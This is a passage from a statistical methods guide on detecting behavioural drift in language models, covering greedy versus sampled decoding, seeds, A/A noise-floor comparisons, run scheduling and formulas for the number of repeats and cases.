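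The first row also shows how little it can take to flip a greedy choice. At 0.52 the two logits are only 0.08 apart. Blagojevich and Sunderland saw a shift of 0.94 after a restart, and a shift that large in the wrong direction could reverse any preference up to about 72%. A greedy flip on a near-tie may therefore be noise, and one run per configuration cannot rule that out. By the formula, hidden noise equivalent to a background temperature of 0.05 would matter only very close to a tie. It would turn a preference of 52 to 48 into one of about 83 to 17, while a preference of 60 to 40 would hold in all but about three runs in 10,000.

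When a decision takes more than one token, greedy decoding can produce a less likely outcome. Suppose a reply can open with "Sure" (probability 0.40), "Sorry" (0.35) or "Unfortunately" (0.25), and the last two lead to a refusal. Greedy decoding always complies, although 60% of replies sampled at temperature 1 are refusals. If a new configuration changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, the greedy answer flips from complying to refusing, but the sampled refusal rate stays at 60%. When a model reasons at length before answering, it makes many such token choices, and no simple formula connects the greedy answer to the sampled probabilities.

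Some interfaces return token probabilities along with the text. If the decision is a single token, an experimenter can read the probability of refusal directly and see both changes in the table without any random draws. Miller recommends this wherever possible. Rounding noise still affects the probabilities, so they need repeats, but far fewer than sampled answers do. The method doesn't work for a decision that follows a chain of reasoning.

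### Why a lower temperature may not make a score more precise

Greedy decoding removes the random draw from each case, but Miller shows that this need not make the average score more precise. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the probability of a right answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between the questions' own averages is 1/12, and the random draw adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4 for one run of one question. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if that probability was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. The draw then adds nothing, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, the same total as before.

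The total variance for a single run is 1/4 either way, so greedy decoding has no advantage here. It does worse with repeats, because averaging sampled runs reduces the variance towards 1/12, while averaging greedy runs leaves it at 1/4. Temperature can also bias the score. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have probabilities above one half.

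This argument is about estimating a score for a wider population of questions, and only part of it applies to a comparison on a fixed list, where each case serves as its own control. The bias remains, because the average greedy change depends on how many cases have a probability of a correct answer that crosses one half. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all fall by 0.04, about 4% of greedy answers flip, and the greedy and sampled averages agree. If every case starts between 0.75 and 1 and falls by 0.20, none crosses and the greedy average does not move. If every case starts between 0.50 and 0.60 and falls by 0.10, all of them cross, and a drift of 10 points looks like a fall from 100% to zero. We cannot tell from greedy results alone which of these situations we are in.

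How much the temperature matters varies a great deal between models. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each multiple-choice question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and called a question consistent if at least nine answers agreed. They did not test greedy decoding. Between the lowest and highest temperatures:

| Model | Consistent questions | Average accuracy |
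|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 53% to 11% | 59.0% to 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% to 50% | 64.5% to 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% to 94% | 80.5% at both |

For the largest of these models, temperature would barely affect the conclusion, at least on questions like these. For the first model, a score at temperature 0.3 is a poor guide to behaviour at 1.0. The middle row is perhaps the most instructive. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of questions with a dependable answer fell by more than a third, which an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed.

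### The case for greedy decoding

The best practical argument for greedy decoding is that it takes fewer runs. In Larsen's runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy run nearly always matched the majority label, while about one run in ten missed it at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three runs raised agreement to 99.7% under greedy decoding and 94.8% at temperature 1. Larsen took the reference label from five runs that included the ones under test, which slightly inflates agreement in both modes. The greedy figures compare greedy runs only with each other, so they do not measure how well a greedy answer predicts the same model's answers at temperature 1.

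Greedy decoding also reduces instability more in some models than in others. Across the four models in Larsen's experiment, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of prompts whose label changed over five runs was 4.9 to 12.0% at temperature 0 and 12.6 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For Qwen 3 8B, the share rose only from 12.0% to 18.4%, so greedy decoding removed about a third of the instability. Some of the remaining label changes came from the judge. When Qwen 2.5 7B produced five byte-identical replies, the judge still gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts.

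In those greedy runs, the label often stayed the same even when the text changed. Llama produced byte-identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Qwen 2.5 still received the same label in all five runs for about 91% of prompts.

Greedy decoding is also more sensitive to small numerical changes. If a team replaces its serving software with a version that should compute exactly the same thing, random draws only add noise to the comparison. If the server's output is perfectly repeatable, one greedy run on each version is enough to show that an output has changed, and the first different token shows where. Nicholson's counts for GPT-4o mini illustrate the advantage. At temperature 0, replacing exact repeats with slightly reworded prompts raised the ratio of distinct answers to runs from 0.24 to 0.57. (With 20 runs, the lowest possible ratio is 0.05,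 when every answer is the same.) At temperature 0.7, the ratio could hardly rise because nearly every answer was already different. A less brittle measure would have shown the change more clearly at that temperature. Word overlap between answers, for example, still fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

Repeating a greedy run is a poor way to average out the remaining noise. If the server load stays the same, a repeat may reproduce the same rounding errors, so ten identical answers can be no more informative than one. Sampled runs make a new random draw each time. Yuan and colleagues sampled the reasoning model at temperature 0.7 on six set-ups in BF16. The standard deviation of its accuracy on the 30 problems was 1.72 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.37 points with 64, compared with 9.15 points for single greedy runs. They recommend sampling with several runs if the budget allows, and using FP32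 when relying on one greedy run.

### What a fixed seed pairs

Within one configuration, fixing the seed can make runs repeatable while keeping the sampling realistic. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, so the software picks the same tokens if the model's probabilities are also the same. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so Larsen's five seeds at temperature 0 were five repeats of the same run.

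Two configurations run with the same seed receive the same random numbers, but their answers can still differ. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below its refusal probability, which is 0.7 under the old configuration and 0.6 under the new one. If both receive the same number, they disagree only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time, and every disagreement reflects the drift. With separate numbers, they would disagree 46% of the time. Sharing the number cuts the variance of the difference from 0.45 to 0.09, so the experiment needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

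That benefit seldom lasts through a long answer. Once the configurations pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the next random numbers in the two runs no longer correspond. A new model may order its vocabulary differently, so that the same number selects an unrelated token from the start. On a shared server, other requests may use up numbers from the same generator, and rounding errors can also break the pairing.

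In Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs, shared seeds seem to have reproduced the same answers in FP32 but not in BF16. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had exactly the same accuracy on all six set-ups, which would be very unlikely if the answers had differed. In BF16, with 16 runs per problem, its accuracy varied by 0.71 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute such variation mostly to numerical precision. Rounding errors do trigger it, but after one has changed a token, the rest of the answer is effectively a new random draw. Ordinary sampling noise could then produce much of the variation by itself. For example, with 480 independent runs and an average within-problem variance of 0.1, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 1.4 points.

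Reusing one fixed seed can also spoil an experiment, because the repeats may all be copies of a single draw. Their agreement then doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary. Each repeat should have its own seed, with the same list of seeds used under both configurations. The repeats are valid either way, and the comparison becomes more precise if matching seeds make the answers correlate across configurations. The analysis should estimate any such gain from the data instead of assuming it. Nicholson reports fixed seeds for the local model, but its answers at temperature 0.7 still varied, so the seed evidently did not restart the draws for each run.

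### Matching the mode to the claim

If the claim is about what users will experience, the experiment should use the decoding settings that users get. These include the temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens, which can remove rare behaviours completely. A product that runs at temperature 0 calls for greedy tests, with repeats spread over different times and server instances. One that runs at 0.7 needs sampled tests at 0.7, even though they require more runs.

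Greedy decoding suits a narrower claim, such as that a new kernel or a restart leaves the computation unchanged. It can also serve as a first screen that takes little compute before a sampled test. A flip marks a case worth repeating, but a screen without flips is weak evidence of safety, because an answer's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without causing a flip.

Claims about rare behaviour need sampling and many repeats. If a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of replies to some request, greedy decoding will probably never show it, while 100 independent sampled runs have an 87% chance of showing it at least once. Larsen estimated that 69% of the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one compliant answer would produce another within five attempts. That figure is probably somewhat high, because it covers only combinations that had already complied. Even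 so, someone who can resend a request can get answers other than the model's most probable one.

Some deployments reject temperature 0, as most of Suzuki's did, so only a sampled comparison is possible. If a team replaces a model it has always run greedily with one that accepts only its default temperature, both the model and the decoding change, and some of the apparent drift may come from the decoding. If the provider discloses the default temperature, the team can separate the two effects by also running the old model at that temperature. The difference between the old model's two settings gives the effect of decoding on that model, and the difference between the old and new models at the shared temperature gives the effect of the replacement.

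## Measuring the noise when nothing has been changed

Repeated runs can disagree under either decoding mode, and the amount of disagreement varies widely between services. *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026) sent hash-verified copies of the same requests to one hosted model between 105 and 1,870 seconds apart, and the model returned exactly the same probabilities every time. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a model acting as judge at temperature 0 changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. Either figure could be badly wrong for another service, so a team has to measure the noise floor of the service it uses.

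### Comparing a configuration with itself

An *A/A comparison* compares a configuration with itself, using the same procedure as the real comparison. Some experiments contain one by accident. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested coding agents on web-development tasks with and without feedback from a simulated user. The simulated user responds only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so it could not have affected the first attempts, which ran under the same configuration in both arms, at temperature 0. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one arm and failed in the other, and 27 of 50 projects got different scores. With another coding model, 12.7% of tasks had different results, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25%.

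A planned A/A comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the cases, the outcome, the grading rules and the schedule of the real comparison.
2. Give the current configuration two labels, A1 and A2, and load each from its own file, just as the test program will later load the old and new configurations.
3. Send the cases under both labels with the planned concurrency (the number of requests in progress at once), the planned retry rule and the planned gaps in time.
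4. Check the log. Every case needs the same hash under both labels, and every run needs a new response identifier.
5. Calculate the figures that the real comparison will report, such as the share of flips and the difference in refusal rates.

Step 4 can rule out data that look suitable. *ReplayLens* (2026) matched 2,160 batches of requests between two logged executions of the same experiment. Both executions had resumed from saved checkpoints, and the stored metadata were not enough to confirm that every reply was newly generated. *ReplayLens* therefore reports the disagreement between the two logs but does not treat it as an estimate of sampling noise.

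The result of step 5 has a direction as well as a size. If the flips are only noise, answers should change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) sent byte-identical requests about diagrams at temperature 0 on different days and found 25 flips one way and 53 the other. Noise alone would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries, so something systematic had probably changed between the sessions. Liu's remedy is to rerun the baseline in the same session as the new condition.

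The size of the noise floor depends on which outcome is measured, because flips in individual results can cancel out in an average. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, ran its whole suite five times on each of ten locally served models. The average score varied little (standard deviation about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1), but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others.

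A noise floor estimated from two runs is also very imprecise. *Beyond Leaderboards* found a difference of 0.056 in accuracy between two identical runs over 20 cases. In a related benchmark by the same group, the measured difference between two arms varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points and a maximum of 32.7 when the group reran the experiment unchanged. *Beyond Leaderboards* therefore does not count an effect as real if it is smaller than the spread of its repeats. This is sensible, but a measured floor is not a significance threshold.

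### What changes between one repeat and the next

Repeats can differ by seconds, hours, days or a restart, and each gap lets different things vary:

| Repeats taken | What can differ between them |
|---|---|
| Back to back in one window | Random draws, and the other requests that share a batch |
| In several windows on one day | Also the load on the service and the machines that handle the requests |
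| On several days | Also the daily and weekly rhythm of use, and changes the provider has not announced |
| On several server instances | Also anything the serving software sets up afresh when it starts |

The A/A runs should differ in every way the real runs will, except for the change being tested. If the old prompt ran on Monday and the new one will run on Tuesday, back-to-back repeats on Monday miss any variation between days. The team needs to run the old prompt on both days or, better, both prompts on both days. If a self-hosted model will restart between the real runs, it should also restart between the A/A runs, because a restart can change the answers even when each running server gives identical answers to repeated cases.

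Because repeats inside one window all share its window term, a hundred of them count as one observation of that window. To see what this does to the precision, suppose the windows shift the refusal rate on a case with a variance of $\sigma_w^2$, and single runs within a window have a variance of $\sigma_e^2$. With $R$ repeats in each of $W$ windows, the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{WR}.$$

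If a case's refusal rate averages 0.70 and varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 repeats in one window estimate that average with a standard error of 0.068. Increasing the repeats in that window to 1,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.052, while ten repeats in each of ten windows give 0.048 with just 100 runs. Treating the 1,000 repeats as independent would give a standard error of 0.014, less than a third of the true value.

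So when the question is how much the service varies over time, the sample size is the number of windows. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured how token probabilities vary between runs, gives the approximate error of an estimated standard deviation $\sigma$ from $N$ independent runs as

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}.$$

With the 50 runs it used for each setting, the error is about 10% of $\sigma$. The error rises to about 35% with five windows and about 71% with two. Most teams will not collect 50 windows, so their estimates of the window noise will be rough.

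### Alternating the configurations

The real comparison needs the same care with time. The easiest schedule to program runs every case under the old configuration and then every case under the new one, and it is the one to avoid. Suppose a team tests an old and a new system prompt that have exactly the same effect. At midday the provider changes something, and the refusal rate on the team's cases rises from 60% to 70% under both prompts. With 400 runs of each prompt, the expected counts of refusals are:

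| Schedule | Prompt | Morning | Afternoon | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt after the other | Old | 240 of 400 | none run | 60% |
| One prompt after the other | New | none run | 280 of 400 | 70% |
| Both prompts in both halves | Old | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 65% |
| Both prompts in both halves | New | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 65% |

Under the first schedule, a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.003, and the team concludes that the new prompt makes the model refuse more. The midday change could also hide a real effect. If the new prompt lowered refusals by ten points, both prompts would show 60%. Under the second schedule, the team reaches the right conclusion in both situations. It can also detect the change in the service by comparing the old prompt's morning and afternoon results.

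If runs within a window strictly alternate (A, B, A, B), each B run comes a little later than its partner, so a gradual change in the service slightly biases the comparison. The order A, B, B, A cancels a steady trend. Shuffling the order within each pair also protects against unexpected patterns, provided the program records the random seed so that others can reconstruct the order.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested whether attaching a blank image makes models refuse more harmless requests, and checked how much the request schedule affected their results. Their program sent the requests with and without the image as separate batches. The two batches started within the same second and overlapped for a median of 77% of their combined running time. As a control, they took 100 prompts, made one request per prompt for each condition, shuffled all 200 requests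 and sent them as a single batch. In this control, the blank image raised refusals by 18 points on Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 22 under the original schedule, and by 42 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 38.

These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so sending the conditions as separate batches probably did little harm, at least when the batches ran at the same time. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, showed a 23-point rise under both schedules. But its responses to all 200 requests were byte-identical to the earlier ones, so Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement is no evidence about scheduling.

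Interleaving is harder when each configuration needs its own server, as when they use different weight formats. An operator with enough hardware can run both servers at once, alternate requests between them, swap the machines halfway through and restart each server several times. An operator with one machine can start the servers one at a time in the order A, B, B, A. Each start then counts as one observation, however many requests the server handles.

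### A replay that looked like overnight drift

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, give the most detailed account of what happens without an A/A comparison. They wanted to know whether a model that sees part of a worked arithmetic solution can judge whether the final answer will be right. Before studying that, they set pass marks for the judge's stability. The judge missed them in both campaigns, so they never studied the original question.

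In the first campaign, the judge gave each of four solutions a probability of being correct, and the order of the four had to stay nearly the same when the requests were repeated in the same window. The pass mark was a median rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.40, although the probabilities moved by a median of only 0.007. These small changes were enough to reorder the solutions because their probabilities were nearly tied. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the smallest gap between neighbouring probabilities was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

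In the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten solutions in a single reply. They sent 100 requests at temperature 0 to a dated version of Qwen3.7 Plus, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same bytes again. At least 99 of the 100 rankings had to match exactly, but only 78 did. Yet every request had received a valid reply, every hash matched, and the model name and other recorded metadata were the same on both days.

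Most of the changes were small. Eleven of the 22 altered rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring solutions. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, so even a low rate of disagreement per pair can make many rankings fail an exact match, as with a form that has many fields.

Zhu and Zhang first called the result "overnight drift", but they had not repeated any requests within a single day, so they could not tell how many of the 22 changes would have appeared after five minutes. They then sent the 100 requests again in ten windows, five on each of two days, at least two hours apart. They decided in advance that a gap of less than 0.03 between same-day and cross-day agreement would count as ordinary noise, and a gap of 0.10 or more as a real effect of the day.

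The ten windows form 20 same-day pairs and 25 different-day pairs. Median agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days. The original 0.78 was within the range for same-day pairs, 0.73 to 0.83. Waiting overnight had therefore made no measurable difference to the judge's consistency.

The 45 pairs are not independent, because they share ten windows. Zhu and Zhang therefore resampled whole windows, which gave a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.04 for the gap. They also divided the ten windows into two imaginary days in all 252 possible ways. In 98% of these divisions, the gap was at least as large as the one between the real days.

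A second round, with 25 windows over five days in August 2026, gave agreement of 0.815 within a day and 0.810 across days. The interval for the gap narrowed to between −0.01 and 0.03. Agreement within a single day ranged from 0.780 on the second day to 0.825 on the first and last, a spread wider than the 0.03 Zhu and Zhang had allowed. They conclude that the second day was noisier, and they found nothing in the checks before that day's runs that could have warned them. The evidence that the second day was noisier is rather weak, because each day had only five windows. Even with ten windows in the first round, the interval around the same-day median ran from 0.77 to 0.83.

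The comparison between days rules out a large change but could also have missed a moderate one. Suppose a request gives one ranking 10 percentage points more often on the second day and another ranking 10 points less often. Its expected agreement across days is then lower than its average agreement within days by only 0.01, the square of the shift. Every request could have shifted in this way by 17 points overnight, and the gap would still have been within the band of 0.03. Liu's count of flips in each direction is better at finding a moderate change if most cases move the same way. The two findings are compatible, and they concern different models and tasks.

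### Other providers, fingerprints and a private server

The instability was not peculiar to one provider. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to four services, in five windows on each of two days. They also recorded the system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the set-up that produced it:

| Model | Median same-day agreement | Same-day minus cross-day | System fingerprint |
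|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | 0.000 | One constant value |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 0.000 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.775 | −0.005 | None |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | 0.000 | None |

None of the four came near 0.99, and the night between the two days made no visible difference on any of them. The fingerprint did not help predict which rankings would match. For GPT-4.1, pairs of replies with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, and pairs with different fingerprints agreed 88.4% of the time. DeepSeek's fingerprint, which included the build, weight precision and date, never changed, but about 12% of DeepSeek's rankings did. A constant fingerprint is therefore no evidence that a service will repeat its answers. The fingerprint is still worth logging, since a new value may indicate a change to investigate.

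Zhu and Zhang also tested their own server, which ran an open-weights model on vLLM with the batch-invariant kernels that made all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers identical. When the server handled one request at a time, 1.28% of the rankings disagreed. With eight streams of other requests running in the background, the rate rose by a factor of 8.4 to 10.75%, which put the server back in the range of the shared services. These figures cover only well-formed replies. When malformed rankings count as disagreements, the rates are 7.2% without the background requests and 17.0% with them.

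This is the best reason to match the concurrency in an A/A comparison. A team that measured its noise floor on an idle server at night and ran its real comparison during the day could underestimate the noise about eightfold. The experiment shows that load can produce as much noise as was seen on the shared services but, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge, it does not show that batching causes the noise there. It covered one model on one type of GPU. They give no figure for the same server with ordinary kernels, so we don't know how much the batch-invariant kernels helped.

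The exact figures should not be carried over to other work. All the requests came from one family of artificial arithmetic tasks, with one prompt template in one language, and the two rounds covered seven days in total. The solutions were often nearly tied, which Zhu and Zhang attribute to their task design, and an exact ranking is about the most noise-sensitive outcome they could have chosen. A check for an obvious refusal would probably have a much lower noise floor on the same services. Other work should still be able to use the method of comparing same-day with cross-day repeats before attributing a difference to the passage of time.

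### A pilot before the pass mark

If each ranking matches with probability 0.805, the chance of reaching the threshold of 99 matches out of 100 is about one in 100 million. Zhu and Zhang set that threshold without measuring how often the judge agreed with itself, and their main recommendation is to always measure this before setting a threshold.

They propose first running a pilot on the service that will run the experiment, to measure the noise floor and, for rankings, the usual gap between candidates. The experimenter then simulates how often a proposed pass mark would accept a healthy judge and a degraded one, and fixes the mark only if the healthy judge passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%.

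For example, suppose a pilot finds that 80% of replies match, and the experimenter wants to catch a fall to 65%. With 100 requests, a pass mark of 74 accepts the healthy judge about 95% of the time and the degraded one about 4% of the time, so it meets both conditions. If the experimenter wants to catch a fall to 75%, no pass mark on 100 requests will do, and the test needs between 450 and 500. (These figures treat the replies as independent and ignore differences between windows, so a real plan needs some margin.)

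A simulation can also show that the outcome being measured has to change. Zhu and Zhang simulated the first campaign with up to 500 samples for each probability, or 748,000 calls in all, and the judge never reached the mark in 500 attempts, because more sampling cannot put tied solutions in order. The outlook was better for the ten-way rankings, which were mostly off by a swap or two. In a simulation based on the measured noise, two rankings that each combined five replies matched exactly 98% of the time, and two that each combined nine matched 99.9% of the time.

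A pilot should also include a change of known size, because an outcome can have low noise and still fail to register a real difference. Zhu and Zhang planted errors in correct solutions and had the judge rank the correct and flawed versions. The judge put the correct solution above one that was wrong by 0.1 to 1% in 79% of comparisons, and above one that was wrong by 10 to 100% in 98.6%. For even larger errors, the figure fell to 90%. The kind of error mattered more than its size, so a pilot that plants only one kind could misrepresent what the judge can detect.

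A pilot also tests the program that sends the requests. In Zhu and Zhang's first attempt at the ten-window study, the setting meant to turn off the model's reasoning never reached the provider. All 100 replies hit the length limit, and none contained a usable ranking. The corrected study took 1,000 calls and cost about three yuan. Running it first would have shown that the pass mark was impossible to meet, and would have taken only about 2% as many requests as the nearly 53,000 attempts in the two campaigns.

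## Choosing how many repeats and how many cases

Once a pilot has measured the noise, the experimenter can work out how many cases, $n$, the real comparison needs and how many repeats, $K$, to run of each case under each configuration. Increasing either number makes the result more precise, but repeats reduce only the noise within each case. How much they help depends on whether the conclusion is about one case, a fixed list of cases or a wider population.

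### The variance of an average difference

For a single case, each run gets an outcome, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The outcomes have a within-case variance of $\sigma_A^2$ under configuration A and $\sigma_B^2$ under B. If an outcome is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. The mean of $K$ independent runs under A has variance $\sigma_A^2/K$. If B also gets $K$ independent runs, and they are independent of the runs under A, the difference between the two means has variance $(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K$.

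Now average the differences over $n$ cases. On a fixed list, the runs are the only source of error, so the average difference $\bar D$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{nK},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are now averages over the cases on the list.

If the cases are a sample from a wider population, let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true differences from case to case. It adds a second term:

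$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

Miller derives this formula and allows a different number of repeats for each configuration. Wang uses the same split, calling the $\omega^2$ part data noise and the rest prediction noise. When both configurations are about equally noisy, it is best to divide the runs evenly between them. Twenty repeats of the old configuration and five of the new one give less precision than ten of each, even though they take five more runs.

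This example assumes 200 cases with an average within-case variance of 0.12 under both configurations, which is the variance of a case with a refusal probability of 0.86. It also assumes that the true differences have a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across cases. The table gives the standard error of the average difference and the smallest average drift that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time (80% power). That drift is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for 80% power).

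| Repeats per configuration | Standard error, sampled cases | Standard error, fixed cases | Detectable drift, sampled cases | Detectable drift, fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

With one repeat, the standard error is about the same whether the team is asking about the fixed list of cases or the wider population they were sampled from, because most of the error comes from noise within cases. Going from five repeats to 20 halves the standard error for the fixed list but reduces the one for sampled cases by less than a third. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error for sampled cases would not fall below 1.0 point, because the 200 cases are only a sample.

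Miller's example compares two models on 198 questions. Increasing the repeats from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, but the stated assumptions, evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, give 1/12, which changes the two figures to 12.9 and 6.8. Two configurations of one model usually resemble each other more than two different models do, so their $\omega^2$ should be smaller and repeats should help more.

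A common mistake is to treat all $nK$ runs as independent observations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* shows the effect on a single model's score. It ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3, giving 495 results per model for each of two prompts. For GPT-4.1, an interval that treats the 495 results as independent is 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is 18.2 points wide for performance on similar problems and 4.1 for performance on those 99 problems. The pooled interval is wrong for both purposes because it treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as new noise in every run.

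### New cases or more repeats

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 runs of each configuration, and it takes no extra work to find new cases. With the variances in the example, the standard error for the wider population is:

- 1.6 points with 1,000 cases run once each;
- 1.8 points with 200 cases run five times each;
- 2.5 points with 50 cases run 20 times each.

This ordering holds in general. If $N = nK$ is the number of runs per configuration, the variance is $(K\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/N$, which for a fixed $N$ increases with $K$ whenever drift differs between cases. Repeats only average out the noise, while new cases also add information about the population.

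If each case is run only once, however, the spread of the observed differences reflects $\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$, and the data cannot separate the three terms. Their sum is enough to calculate a standard error for the wider population, but the standard error for a fixed list must leave out $\omega^2$. That requires an estimate of the noise, which takes at least two repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* concludes that estimating the noise is the main reason to repeat runs on its benchmark, since extra repeats did little to make the scores more precise.

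New cases are not always free either. Somebody has to write them, check them and perhaps agree on the correct answers. If preparing a case costs $c_p$, one run costs $c_g$, and both configurations have within-case variance $\sigma^2$, the best number of repeats for a given budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 c_p}{\omega^2 c_g}}.$$

In the example, if preparing a case costs as much as ten runs, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.12 \times 10 / 0.02}$, or about eight repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives a formula of the same form for a single score, with the variance between problems in place of $\omega^2$. With its measured variances, repeats are worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five repeats are best when a problem costs about 88. A moderate error in the cost estimate widens the interval only slightly. If a problem actually costs about 880 runs,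 five repeats give an interval 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if it costs about 8.8, the interval is 9% wider.

These results seem to contradict Wang, who argues that averaging over repeats can greatly increase the power of a comparison. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of a score by a median factor of only 1.34 across 14 of the models, narrowing a typical confidence interval by 14%. In the illustration above, they would reduce the variance for sampled cases by a factor of 0.26/0.02 = 13.

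Most of the apparent contradiction arises because they measure different quantities. Problems vary widely in difficulty, which limits the precision of a single score no matter how many times each problem is run. When two configurations run the same cases, the difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving run-to-run noise and a usually smaller variation in drift from case to case. On MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from data noise in the difference between two models was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that both pairing the questions and averaging the repeats reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

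The benefit of repeats also depends on temperature. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used 0.3 for most models, and about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. On a benchmark of code questions, Wang found that data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, although their total was about the same. Repeats should therefore help more at 0.8 than at 0.2. Both studies measured correctness, so their results may not carry over to refusals or style.

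Cases that come in groups add less information than the same number of independent cases. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one score tripled. Ten questions about one document, or ten customer requests copied from one template, may add little more information than one or two independent cases. Adding documents is then better than adding questions about the same documents.

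### Errors that more repeats leave in place

Both formulas leave out the variation between windows. If each configuration runs in $W$ windows of its own, and a window shifts the average outcome with variance $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of the difference gains a third term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{nK} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{W}.$$

Neither adding cases nor adding repeats reduces the new term. Suppose a window typically shifts the average refusal rate by two points in the 200-case example. If each configuration runs in a single window of its own, the standard error at five repeats rises from 1.8 points to 3.4. Spreading the five repeats over five windows lowers it to 2.2.

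Running both configurations in the same windows removes the term completely only if each window affects them equally. If heavy load affects one weight format more than another, part of the term remains, and the comparison still needs several windows.

### How many repeats one case needs

For a single case, such as a request that a company must always refuse, there is nothing to average over except repeats. Setting $n = 1$ and $\omega^2 = 0$ in Miller's formula gives the number of repeats per configuration for 80% power at the 5% level:

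$$K = \frac{7.85\,\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}{(p-q)^2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new probabilities and 7.85 is the square of $1.96 + 0.84$, calculated before rounding. Some illustrative values:

| Old probability | New probability | Repeats per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 40 |

Detecting a drift half as large takes roughly four times as many repeats. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact test needs somewhat more repeats, about 103 instead of 91 in the second row. The formula also assumes independent runs, so these numbers apply to fresh draws spread over several windows.

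With three repeats per configuration, Fisher's exact test, the usual two-sided test for yes-or-no outcomes, can never give a significant result at the conventional 0.05 level. The test calculates how often chance alone would divide the outcomes at least as unevenly as the data do. Suppose the model refuses in all three runs under the old configuration and in none of the three under the new one. If the configuration makes no difference, the three refusals are equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs, and there are 20 ways to choose three runs from six. In two of those 20, all the refusals fall under the same configuration, so the *p*-value is 2/20 = 0.10, the smallest possible with three repeats per configuration.

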